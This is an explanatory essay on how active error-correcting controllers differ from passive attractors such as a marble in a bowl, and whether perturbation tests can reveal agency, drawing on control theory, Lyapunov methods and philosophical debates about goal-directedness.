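# Active error correction and passive attractors as a test of agency

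## What are attractors, controllers and agents?

Many systems return to a particular condition after something disturbs them. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back, overshoots the bottom a few times and comes to rest there. When somebody opens a window in winter, a room with a thermostat cools, the heating comes on, and the room warms up to 20 degrees again. Records of the marble's position and the room's temperature would look much alike, but the two returns have different causes. The thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a chosen value and switches the heating according to the gap. The marble returns without anything measuring where it is, because gravity and the slope push it towards the bottom and friction slows it to a stop.

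Can this difference be defined precisely, and would disturbing a system reveal it? These questions matter for agency because persistence despite obstacles is a traditional sign that a system has a goal, and philosophers use the marble as a counterexample. They also matter for artificial intelligence, where researchers push trained systems off course and watch whether they come back. The terms needed to answer them come mostly from the mathematics of dynamical systems and from control engineering.

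### States, attractors and basins

The *state* of a system is the list of quantities that determine how it will behave next. For the marble, these are its position and velocity, three numbers each. Position alone is not enough, since a marble at the bottom may be still or moving. How the marble reached its present position and velocity does not affect what it does next. In the words of course notes from Purdue University, the state "summarizes" the past.

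An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards and stays near. The marble's attractor is the state of lying still at the bottom of the bowl, where friction brings it to rest. Without friction, the marble would roll back and forth forever, staying near the bottom but never settling. FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior*, a companion page to a standard control textbook, distinguishes equilibrium points that a system only stays near from those it converges to. An attractor can also be a loop of states that the system keeps cycling through.

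The *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which a system ends up at a given attractor. The Santa Fe Institute's Complexity Explorer glossary compares it with the drainage basin of a river, where all the surface water flows to the lowest point. The marble's starting state includes its speed as well as its position, so a marble at the bottom of the bowl is outside the basin if it starts with enough speed to clear the rim.

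### Plants, controllers and error

Control engineers divide a system such as the heated room into parts. The *plant* is the part being controlled, here the room. The *controller* receives a signal from a sensor and acts on the plant in response, here through the heater. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the controlled quantity away from its target. The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* course lists opening doors, changes in the weather and the number of people in the house as examples for the thermostat.

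The target value is called the *set point*, and control that depends on the measured gap between the actual value and the set point is called *error feedback*. Åström and Murray (2006), in a draft of their textbook *Feedback Systems*, use the thermostat as the stock example, but add that a good thermostat switches the heating off slightly before the room reaches the set point, because heaters and sensors respond with a delay. Their general notion of feedback covers any two dynamical systems that influence each other, with or without a sensor or a target, so the word "feedback" alone doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the marble.

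*Open-loop action* does not depend on any measurement of the present state. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for the same hours whether the room is cold or hot.

A small calculation shows how these terms fit together. Suppose that a room loses heat in proportion to the gap between indoors and outdoors:

dT/dt = 0.1 (A − T) + h

Here T is the room's temperature, A is the temperature outside, h is the warming from the heater in degrees per hour, and 0.1 describes how leaky the walls are. If it is 0 degrees outside and the heater is off, the room drifts to 0 degrees from any starting temperature. The plant therefore has an attractor before anyone installs a controller, although the temperature it settles at is uncomfortably cold.

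If the heater runs open-loop at a constant 2 degrees per hour, the room settles at 20 degrees, where the losses balance the heating. If somebody opens a window for ten minutes and shuts it, the temperature falls and then climbs back to 20, although nothing has measured it. The room does not return to 20 under a lasting disturbance. If the outside temperature drops to −10 and stays there, the room cools to 10 degrees and remains there.

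The heating can also depend on the error, with h = 0.9 (20 − T), which engineers call proportional control. The equation becomes dT/dt = 18 − T, and the combined system has a new attractor at 18 degrees. This is below the set point because the heater produces no heat without an error, a drawback of proportional control that Åström and Murray point out. But when the outside temperature falls to −10, the room cools by one degree instead of ten. It also recovers from a brief disturbance ten times as fast as it would with the leaky walls alone.

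*Integral control* removes the remaining shortfall. It responds to the error accumulated over time, so the heating keeps rising as long as the room is too cold. If the heater is strong enough and the control loop does not oscillate, the temperature can settle only at exactly 20 degrees. The state of the combined system then includes both the temperature and the accumulated error. The common household thermostat is cruder than either. It turns the heating fully on or fully off, so the temperature typically swings a little above and below the set point, and the attractor is a loop.

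A system can therefore be controlled and also have an attractor. A working controller gives the combined system its own attractor, which may lie somewhere the plant alone would never have settled. Sometimes the plant has no useful attractor without the controller. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was unstable, and Åström and Murray note that it would crash if the pilot let go of the stick. The autopilot that Sperry developed in 1912 used a gyro-stabilised pendulum to sense the vertical and moved the stick whenever the nose pointed up or down. With the autopilot running, level flight became a state the aircraft returned to. The marble and the thermostat both have attractors, so the contrast between them must lie in how those attractors come about.

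### Two meanings of "passive"

*Passive stability* here means that a system returns to a state without using a part that measures the deviation and acts on it. The marble's return is passive in this sense, and the thermostat's is active. Engineers use "passive" differently, calling a component a *passive device* if it can never give out more energy than it has taken in.

Borja and Ortega (2026), in *Introduction to Passivity-based Control*, state the engineering definition as an inequality. A system with input u and output y is passive if there is a function S of its state, never negative, such that

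S(at time t) ≤ S(at the start) + the integral of u·y from the start to t

S represents stored energy, and u·y is the power flowing in. The energy extracted from the system therefore cannot exceed what it held at the start plus what has flowed in since. The definition concerns only energy, so it applies whether or not the system contains a sensor or compares anything with a target.

A controller can therefore be a passive device. In one method that Borja and Ortega describe, a passive controller is connected to a passive plant, and the combined system is also passive. The designer first shapes the total energy like a bowl, with its minimum at the desired state, and then adds damping, which drains energy until the system arrives there. *Optimal Virtual Model Control for Robotics* (2024) describes a controller made of imaginary springs and dampers attached to points on the robot. For a simple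 spring, the controller computes the force F = kz, where z is the spring's extension and k its stiffness, and the robot applies that force. The robot moves as though real springs held it, and the control action can be passive in the engineer's sense. But the force depends on a signal about where the robot is, so the robot is not passively stable in the sense that the marble is.

### Flint's optimizing systems

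Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) does not divide a system into plant and controller. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The system must include both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. One example is a building site sealed off together with its builders, materials and blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day, and the site still ends up with a house that matches the blueprint.

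The definition does exclude some things. If you move one ball on a billiard table while the others are rolling, they all come to rest in a different arrangement. If you nudge a satellite, it stays in its new orbit, although the essay later gives a satellite as an example of a stable loop of states, which is hard to reconcile with this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a molecule placed outside doesn't tend to go back in, and the target set is no smaller than the basin.

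Flint acknowledges that the concept is very close to a dynamical system with an attractor. A review beneath the essay calls the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a push must by definition return to the attractor. The reviewer is right as long as the state includes everything a perturbation could alter. The clause is still useful for planning experiments, because it draws attention to which quantities one can disturb and by how much.

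The essay's first worked example is a program that computes the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)². Starting from x = 1, it repeatedly calculates the expression's slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and later guesses rise towards 1.41421. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses fall towards the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such a change.

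The basin for the code in the essay is smaller than Flint claims when he describes it as every number that the computer can represent. Overwriting x with −1 makes the program converge on the negative root. Overwriting it with 0, where the slope is zero, makes the program stop at once with the wrong answer. If x is above about 22.4, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the guesses diverge. Starting values between 0.1 and 15 lead to the correct root.

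A later example is a ball in a valley, which is essentially the marble in its bowl. The ball will still reach the bottom if its position or velocity changes, but not if it is turned into a cube. The next example adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A capable robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it for good. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, since a single altered bit in its memory may disable it and a reversed sign in its code may make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

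Flint compares such systems on three measures. *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large, without changing where it ends up. *Duality* is how clearly one can distinguish the part that optimizes from the part being optimized. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, but a tree is not, because it can regrow a lost branch or even its whole trunk without any separate part being responsible for the growth. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target and leave it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells will make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but a tree would need new genes in all of its cells at once to grow differently shaped leaves, and no microscopic change will generally make a ball roll to a different place.

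The thermostat is close to the robot on the last two measures. Its controller is a separate box on the wall, and turning the dial from 20 to 22 moves the target without changing the sensor or heater. Tilting the bowl also moves the marble's resting place, but it shifts the entire landscape rather than one small part of it.

Despite these contrasts, Flint holds that the ball and the robot differ in degree, connected by a series of intermediate systems that form "a continuous gradient of increasing robustness". This is persuasive about robustness, but it does not settle whether having a part that measures error is also a matter of degree, because a very deep bowl may be more robust than a poor thermostat and still measure nothing. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, uses the name "attractors as boring optimization" for the underlying difficulty, which is that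 most definitions count any system settling into an attractor, while people are generally interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive.

### A working meaning of "agent"

Optimizing systems and agents are different classes. Flint counts the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent, and the robot with a ball to deliver as both. Here *agent* will mean a system that takes in information about its surroundings and selects its actions for their effect on some outcome, so that it would act differently if the outcome required it. The marble fails this test because it doesn't select actions. Whether the thermostat passes depends on what counts as selecting. The meaning of *agent* is contested. The review beneath Flint's essay, for instance, equates agency with optimization plus learning, and objects that the definition of an optimizing system leaves learning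 out. A separate objection is that a program can also optimize in a single step, without trial and correction.

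## Why is the marble in a bowl a problem for theories of goals?

A woodpecker hunting for grubs has a goal, unlike a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In the mid-twentieth century, several scientists and philosophers tried to explain this difference without mentioning minds or intentions, so that one definition would cover woodpeckers, kidneys and homing torpedoes. They looked for the difference in behaviour, especially in how a system reaches the same outcome despite interference, but their definitions kept including the marble.

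### Goals defined by behaviour

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed, but that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that act to reduce the gap between the present situation and a desired one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) turned this idea into a classification based only on an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure.

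They first divide behaviour by the source of its energy. An object behaves actively if it supplies the energy for its response, and passively if the energy comes from the immediate input, as when somebody throws a stone. (This differs from both meanings of "passive" in the previous section.) Only active behaviour can be purposeful in their scheme. They reserve the word *teleological*, from the Greek for "end", for purposeful behaviour in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. A torpedo that steers towards its target qualifies, but a clock doesn't, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition.

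The marble fails at the first division, between active and passive behaviour, because the energy that carries it back came from whoever pushed it up the side. But the source of the energy seems to have little to do with goals. Their examples of passive behaviour also include a soaring bird, which draws its energy from the air and may still be heading for a destination. Rosenblueth and Wiener also didn't insist on excluding simple systems. Tugby notes in *Teleology* that by 1950 they seemed happy to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed.

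Three later writers developed the approach. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defined adaptation by what a system would do if circumstances were different. Richard Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) emphasised the range of conditions from which a system reaches the same end. Ernest Nagel gave the most formal version in *The Structure of Science* (1961). In his account, several parts of a system affect whether it stays in its goal state. Nagel calls a change in one of these parts a "primary variation" if it would take the system out of the goal state when the other parts stayed the same. The system is goal-directed if the other parts change in a way that keeps it in the goal state or brings it back. The wider the range of variations it can compensate for, the more goal-directed it is.

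Nagel's main example is the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. After a long drink, the kidneys remove water from the blood faster and the muscles release less into it. After heavy sweating, the kidneys remove water more slowly and the muscles release more. In lectures given in 1977, Nagel defended this approach against two rivals. One ties goals to intentions, but a tadpole turns into a frog without intending to. The other ties goals to a stored program, but a knee jerk follows a program and has no goal.

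The approach relies on two properties, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system has *plasticity* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It has *persistence* if it makes compensating changes that keep it on course when a disturbance within some range would otherwise prevent the outcome. An experimenter can test for both without opening the system, by starting it in different places and putting obstacles in its way.

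The marble has both properties. It reaches the bottom from any side of the bowl, and it still gets there if somebody flicks it on the way down. A pendulum slowed by air resistance has them too, because it comes to rest at its lowest point however the wind has pushed it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the "equilibrium problem". A marble that changes direction after a flick meets the definition. Replying that it merely rolls and makes no *compensating* changes doesn't exclude it, because the definition was supposed to explain what compensating is.

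One response is to accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel thought this would make the concept useless, because nearly every process would qualify. Bedau adds that a faulty regulator, which holds its system steadily at the wrong value, would then count as aiming at that value. Tugby is more sympathetic, because if plasticity and persistence come in degrees, the marble could be goal-directed to a lesser degree than a homing missile. Flint also treats optimizing systems as a matter of degree. Another response is that a system has a goal only if people care about the state it returns to. Bedau objects that undiscovered organisms have goals nobody cares about, and that caring where a marble ends up does not give it a goal.

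All these arguments rely on confident judgements about which systems have goals, and Nagel was not always confident. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a passage from the 1961 book in which Nagel recalls that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Nagel leaves open whether the current distinction between systems that have goals and those that don't always has an objective basis. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, similarly complains that writers throughout the debate took such judgements as data and tested their definitions against them.

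### Conditions S1 to S4

Nagel's remedy was to require that a goal-directed system have "orthogonal", or independent, variables. Two variables are independent if any value of one can occur with any value of the other at the same moment. It is hard to say which variables must meet this requirement. Bedau checks whether several readings of the idea and some successors, labelled S1 to S6, exclude systems without goals and keep those with them.

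S1 requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. This excludes an idealised marble or pendulum, which is governed by gravity alone. It does not exclude a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature, or one hanging from a balloon, where gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Temperature and air pressure are independent of gravity, so both pendulums pass, though Bedau sees no reason to think that they have acquired goals. Most real pendulums would pass too, as would a marble in a bowl floating on a pond. S1 therefore admits blood regulation, but it excludes almost nothing.

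In the rubber and balloon pendulums, only gravity pulls the bob back, so S2 requires at least two independent *restoring* forces. Blood regulation has two restoring variables, the kidneys and the muscles. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath it also has two, gravity and the magnet, and it seems no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. S2 may also exclude too much, though Bedau does not raise this. A ship whose autopilot steers with a single rudder would fail S2 if only the rudder brought it back on course.

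To exclude the magnetic pendulum, S3 adds that the restoring variables must be coordinated, which gravity and the magnet are not. This also excludes blood regulation, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water in the blood, not to each other. Bedau holds that S3 also admits some complex systems without goals, but leaves the examples to another paper.

S4 instead requires the forces that push a system away from its goal to be independent of those that bring it back. All the pendulums fail this test because the pull on the bob depends on how far something has displaced it. Bedau says instead that they fail because the two forces are equal and opposite at every moment, which cannot be right for a swinging bob, since balanced forces would not accelerate it. The correction also depends on the disturbance in every system that works as it should. Kidneys that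 removed water regardless of how much had entered the blood would be useless, so S4 excludes blood regulation along with the pendulums.

### Nagel's governor and the broken bowl

Nagel's response to this objection comes closest to the idea of a separate controller. According to S5, disturbances and corrections go together in a goal-directed system, but the system itself must bring this about. Apart from the system's own action, the two must be independent.

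The example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine near a chosen speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which spread further apart as they spin faster. As they spread, a linkage narrows the steam valve, so an engine that has sped up gets less steam. Nagel points out that if somebody unhitches the governor, the engine can run at any speed while the arms stand at any angle. The construction of the machine, rather than any law of nature, ties the speed to the angle. For a marble, by contrast, Nagel thinks the laws of motion alone tie the restoring force to the displacement.

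Bedau replies that the marble would no longer return if the bowl lost its sides, so its correction also depends on the structure of the system. S5 still classifies the governor and blood regulation as goal-directed, but it once again includes the marble too.

This defeats S5 as Nagel worded it, but breaking the bowl differs from unhitching the governor. Unhitching the governor leaves the engine, the arms and the valve working, so an engineer could then set the valve by hand, wide open at high speed or almost shut at low speed. Breaking the bowl destroys the thing that pushes the marble back. While the bowl is whole, its push depends on where the marble is, so nobody can make it push a marble at the bottom the way it pushes one on its steep side. The engine has an intermediate quantity, the valve setting, that can vary separately from the speed, and the bowl has no such quantity.

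A stricter version of S5 could use this difference by requiring that someone could cut the connection between the disturbance and the correction without damaging either the plant or the source of the correction. But a marble on a flat table, joined to a post by a spring, would pass this test even though nothing measures where the marble is. Unhooking the spring damages neither it nor the marble, and afterwards the marble can be at any position while the spring has any length. The marble on a spring still differs from the governed engine because the stretched spring itself pulls the marble back, while the governor's arms only adjust a valve and the steam does the work.

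### S6 and a condition missing from the list

S6, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. This plausibly excludes the marble while still counting blood regulation as goal-directed. Bedau's counterexample is a deliberately absurd pendulum. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band from the bob of another pendulum, in a chamber without gravity, and swings above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature in the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band. The causes are complex and remote, as S6 requires, but the pendulum still has no goal.

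Bedau concludes that no amount of complexity will turn a pendulum into a goal-directed system. But none of his additions measures the bob's position and responds to it. Traffic on the bridge lengthens or shortens the rubber band in the same way whether the bob is swinging or still. If instead a camera tracked the bob and a circuit strengthened the magnet as the bob strayed, the device would be simpler than Bedau's but would contain a controller. It is much less obvious that this device would have no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum.

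Bedau therefore deliberately omits from his list the condition that a sensed signal must mediate the correction. In a note, he sets aside accounts that define goals by internal causes such as negative feedback. He says that analogous conclusions apply to them, but does not give the argument. Yet the debate began with this condition, since Rosenblueth and colleagues required "signals from the goal" to guide teleological behaviour. An early cybernetics paper, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, summed up the idea by saying that energy did not matter and that information went around the circuit.

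Tugby considers negative feedback and finds that it excludes the pendulum and the marble, because a feedback mechanism has something resembling a sensor. But Tugby's explanation of feedback also quotes the broad sense of the word, in which some of a machine's output returns as input, a sense that Rosenblueth and colleagues mention only to put aside. That sense can cover the marble too, so it is the requirement of a sensor and an error that excludes the marble. A later section covers whether information can make that requirement precise.

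### Is value the missing ingredient?

Bedau's own answer is that the marble's return benefits no one and nothing. Hunting for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and the governor benefits the people who use the engine. In Bedau's sense, behaviour is good for something only if it serves the interests of a thing that can be better or worse off in its own right. Water is good for a plant, but the water that keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath is not good for the whirlpool, because the whirlpool has no interests.

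To support this, Bedau gives examples in which the marble gains value but moves exactly as it did before. In one, an animal's organ of balance contains a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. In another, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to test its stability. In both cases, the marble now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that the animal's complexity does not explain the difference, because a solar system can be complex, and can contain simple equilibrium systems, without having any goals.

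The example shows that value can give the marble a function, but not that it gives it a goal. Bedau says only that the marble and bowl have become *part* of a goal-directed system. Tugby points out that coat pegs and fridge magnets also have functions in what people do, but are too simple to have goals.

Value also fails to separate the marble from the thermostat. A heavy keel brings a yacht upright after a gust, which is very good for the crew, but the keel measures nothing. Tugby describes an opposite case, raised by Rosenblueth and Wiener in 1950, in which a weapon hunts down innocent people although its designer never intended it to. Its behaviour might benefit nobody. Bedau allows that a system can have a goal because somebody believed or intended its behaviour to be valuable, but nobody intended these deaths. It would still help anyone trying to escape to think of the weapon as pursuing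 them.

Some freshwater plankton are a real example of animals that control one thing and benefit from another. They move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's claim that experiments with artificial light can show the goal of this movement, which is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, and Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. Disturbing the animals therefore identifies the quantity they respond to, while asking what is good for them identifies something that usually accompanies it. Bedau can accept this, since he claims only that value is necessary for a goal, not sufficient. But a theory of goals then needs something besides value to determine which outcome is the goal.

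### Is a goal just an attractor?

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen gives nearly the opposite answer in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, where he interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. A system is far from equilibrium if it needs a continuing flow of energy or material to stay as it is, as a candle flame needs wax and oxygen. On this view, persistence needs no special explanation, because it follows from the definition of a basin of attraction.

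The words "far from equilibrium" exclude the marble, which needs no supply of energy or matter to stay at the bottom of a bowl. But a system can be far from equilibrium without correcting errors. The room with the open-loop heater in the previous section needed a constant flow of heat and recovered from a brief disturbance, although nothing measured its temperature. The whirlpool in the bath also lasts only while water flows through it. Heylighen also requires a certain degree of resilience, which these examples may lack, but a marble in a deep bowl is resilient too.

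*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows what the attractor view can explain. It used Lenia, a simulation in which every cell of a grid holds a number between 0 and 1. At each step, a fixed rule raises or lowers each cell's number based on a weighted average of the cells around it. Under some rules, a small patch of active cells keeps its shape and glides across the grid. Researchers call such patches creatures, although each is only a pattern of numbers.

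Cool and colleagues put four kinds of creature into ten environments with regions that the cells could not read. A cell near one of these regions averaged only the readable cells, so those cells counted for more. Each creature started in the middle, facing each of 360 directions in turn, and the simulation ran for 2,000 steps. Contact with an unreadable region could make a creature fade away, turn into something else or grow out of control. Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from the regions or skirt their edges, although nobody had designed them to, while the fourth died on contact.

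To find out how the creatures turned, the researchers blocked a three-by-three square of cells at one place after another on each creature's body. Blocking one flank made a creature turn toward the other side. The sharpest turns came from blocking places next to those where a block killed the creature or stopped it from recovering. Creatures turned sharply only when they had spent some time badly out of shape before recovering.

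The attractor here is a family of states that share one shape but differ in position and direction. After a disturbance, the creature regains its shape but not necessarily its direction, because the rules don't favour any direction. If a disturbance pushes it close to the edge of its basin, it has a longer path back and can end up facing a different way. The kind that died could also face any direction, but blocking it almost anywhere along its front killed it before it could turn.

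This explains avoidance without finding any part of the creature that represents danger. It does not explain why the creatures turn away from the regions instead of towards them. Cool and colleagues describe the direction of the turn as a property of each creature that could have been otherwise, and they cannot yet predict from a set of rules whether its creatures will avoid anything. It is also unclear whether avoidance is the creatures' goal. They return to their shape, and if that is their goal, the turning is a useful side effect. Every cell on the grid, inside a creature or outside, applies the same rule to its neighbours, and no separate part measures how far the shape has strayed, although Cool and colleagues describe the creatures as sensing the regions from a distance.

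Heylighen's restriction is also hard to apply to Lenia, which has no obvious equivalent of energy. Cool and colleagues object that the restriction would deny goals to creatures that meet many of the traditional criteria. They suggest instead grading systems by the complexity of their attractors and basins, which would put the marble and the Lenia creatures on a single scale. The study does not yet provide a measure of that complexity. The project is reasonable, but it answers the equilibrium problem by accepting that the marble has a little of whatever the scale measures.

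### Goals that a system never reaches

Systems also pursue goals they never reach, which is a problem for any theory that identifies a goal by where the system ends up. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light. If it turns too far, the light is then on its other side, so it turns back even further, and its swings grow until it misses. They compare this with patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

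Suppose, for example, that a heating and cooling system is set to 20 degrees, and each hour it changes the room's temperature by 2.5 times the error it has just measured. A room that is one degree too cold becomes 1.5 degrees too warm, then 2.25 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. The system measures the error and acts to reduce it every time, but 20 degrees is not an attractor. If the designer replaced 2.5 with 0.5, the error would halve every hour. On the attractor view, 20 degrees is the goal of the second version but not the first. The attractor view can also give the wrong goal for a stable controller. The proportional heater in the previous section had a set point of 20 degrees but settled at 18, so on this view its goal would be 18 degrees.

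The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching at a mousehole where no mouse ever comes. The cat would have behaved the same way so far if it were waiting for some other food, so its behaviour alone doesn't explain why catching a mouse is its goal. A natural answer is that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared. But Scheffler points out that it would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it wasn't waiting for cream. Tugby adds a case in which this answer gives the cat too few goals instead of too many. If the owner would offer the cat some salmon just as the mouse came out, the cat would ignore the mouse, although it had been waiting for one.

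One can add "unless something interferes", but the list of what counts as interference would be endless, and without the list the claim is only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Tugby notes that philosophers met the same obstacles when they tried to define fragility as what would happen if something struck the object. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property of a system, which explains what the system would do but does not consist of facts about what it would do. The difficulty also affects perturbation experiments, because an experimenter who produces a mouse, or a bowl of cream, finds out what the cat does next, but the disturbance may have given the cat a new goal.

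Another reply is Fred Adams's 1979 proposal that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, which for a thermostat might be the position of the dial. Tugby objects that a thermostat has nothing like a mind, so it can represent a temperature only metaphorically. This objection doesn't apply to the weaker claim that the dial's position determines the temperature at which the measured error is zero, whether or not the room ever reaches it. On this account, the goal is 20 degrees both for the room with growing temperature swings and for the room that settles at 18. The marble has no such setting, and the bottom of the bowl is special only because marbles come to rest there. Nobody knows where to look for an equivalent setting in the cat.

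## Can a spring and a feedback controller behave in the same way?

An experimenter can test for plasticity and persistence by pushing a system around. But a motor with sensors can imitate a spring so exactly that nobody pushing on the object it holds could tell the two apart. Distinguishing them usually requires interfering with some other part of the machine.

### Two machines with the same equation

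Imagine two machines, each with a 1 kg mass that slides without friction along a straight track. In the first machine, a spring and a damper join the mass to a wall. The spring pulls the mass back towards its rest position with 4 newtons for every metre of displacement. The damper works like the cylinder on a self-closing door and resists motion with 4 newtons for every metre per second of speed. If x is the distance from the rest position, v is the velocity and F is whatever force the experimenter applies, Newton's second law gives

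dv/dt = −4x − 4v + F

The second machine has no spring or damper. Sensors measure the position and velocity of the mass, and a circuit makes a motor push with a force of 4(0 − x) − 4v, where 0 is the set point. Newton's second law now gives

dv/dt = 4(0 − x) − 4v + F = −4x − 4v + F

The two equations are the same. For a given starting position, starting velocity and force F, the equation has only one solution, so both masses follow the same path. If somebody pulls either mass 1 metre aside and lets go, its position after t seconds is (1 + 2t)e^(−2t). It is 0.41 metres from the centre after one second and 0.09 metres after two, and it never overshoots. A sharp tap or an hour of random shaking would not reveal a difference either, since each only changes F.

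The experimenter also does the same work in both cases, half a joule to push the mass slowly to 0.5 metres. The spring stores that energy and returns it when the experimenter lets go. The motor may turn it into heat and later draw another half joule from its battery, but the experimenter can't feel the difference.

Engineers use this equivalence deliberately. TU Delft's *Motion Control* lecture slides describe a CD player whose lens must stay within 0.2 micrometres of a track that wobbles by 200 micrometres, 25 times a second. A sensor measures how far the lens has strayed, and an actuator pushes it back with a proportional force. For a 10-gram lens, this requires a "virtual stiffness" of about 250,000 newtons per metre, as though a spring joined the lens to the track. *Impedance and Interaction Control* (Hogan and Buerger, 2005) notes that when a virtual spring and damper hold a robot arm,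 the controller can move their imaginary anchor.

*Impedance Control* (Hogan, 1985), a paper on robot arms, turns the equivalence into a general postulate that no controller can make a machine's behaviour towards its surroundings distinguishable from that of a purely physical system. Hogan notes in a footnote that this somewhat resembles the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's. He assumes the postulate rather than proving it, but it is hard to see how it could fail, because a controller can only act on the world through forces.

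A real motor has a maximum force. If that maximum is 10 newtons, the motor stops matching the spring once the mass is more than 2.5 metres away. This would distinguish the motor from the spring in the first machine, but not from a spring whose pull also levelled off at 10 newtons.

### Descent on a landscape

Any stable system runs downhill on some landscape, whether or not anything is controlling it. This includes the mass that the motor steers towards a target, as well as the marble and the mass on a spring, so running downhill doesn't distinguish the motor from the spring.

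This landscape is called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It assigns every state of a system a height, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. Kellett (2015) explains in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* that the method is powerful because anyone who finds such a function can show that the system is stable without solving its equations.

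The obvious height for the mass on a spring is its energy, ½v² + 2x². The energy changes at the rate −4v², so it never rises, but it also momentarily stops falling whenever the mass is still, as at the instant of release. A slightly different function avoids this:

V = 7x² + (x + v)²

dV/dt = −8x² − 6v²

This V decreases in every state except rest at the centre. The calculation uses only the equation of motion, which both machines share, so the same V works for the motor. In the first machine, the 2x² term in the energy is energy stored in the stretched spring. The second machine doesn't store this energy, but V decreases in the same way as its mass moves.

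Finding a Lyapunov function proves that a system is stable. Converse theorems prove the reverse, that every *asymptotically* stable system has such a function. Asymptotic stability means that a system starting close enough to the equilibrium stays close and eventually settles there. Lyapunov proved the converse for linear systems, those whose equations contain only multiples of the state variables. According to Kellett, mathematicians had largely settled the question for ordinary differential equations by the end of the 1950s. *On global Lyapunov functions being Morse* (Jongeneel, 2026) gives the modern version for an equilibrium that attracts every starting state, in which the function is also smooth and rises without limit in all directions.

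The theorem guarantees that a landscape exists but doesn't give a formula for it. Jongeneel mentions a stable system of two short polynomial equations that has no polynomial landscape, though it does have one containing a logarithm. For the heated room with proportional control, the landscape is easy to write down. The room's temperature follows dT/dt = 18 − T, so it too descends a landscape, the curve ½(T − 18)², at a rate equal to the slope.

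The shape of the landscape also doesn't show whether a system contains a controller. Jongeneel proves that if small deviations decay exponentially, a smooth change of coordinates turns the landscape into a quadratic bowl. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) show in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity* that a continuous change of coordinates can turn the motion of any system with a single, globally attracting equilibrium into dy/dt = −y, even if deviations decay more slowly than exponentially. Any two such systems with the same number of state variables can therefore be converted into each other by a continuous change of coordinates.

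Whether a system that moves downhill also follows the steepest slope, as a gradient-following program does, depends on how one measures distance between states. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, reports a 2012 theorem that, for a suitable measure of distance, every ordinary differential equation with a strictly falling Lyapunov function follows the steepest slope. Bílý (2014), in *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points*, notes that the theorem defines this measure only away from equilibria.

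*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) shows how a gradient description can break down at the equilibrium. The system dx/dt = −x descends the landscape x⁴, whose slope is 4x³. Matching the speed to the slope requires dividing the slope by 4x². This factor is zero at the equilibrium, so it cannot measure distance there. The landscape ½x² avoids the problem. The limitation is therefore technical and applies equally to controlled and uncontrolled systems. The existence of a landscape shows that a system is stable but does not explain what makes it stable.

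### Interventions that break the tie

The two machines respond differently when somebody interferes with the measurement. Suppose both have a position sensor, but in the spring machine it only drives a display. An experimenter adjusts both sensors to read 0.3 metres too high. The spring still brings its mass to rest at 0, while the display shows 0.3. The motor's force depends on the sensor reading, so it becomes −4(x + 0.3) − 4v, and the mass settles at −0.3 metres, where the sensor reads zero.

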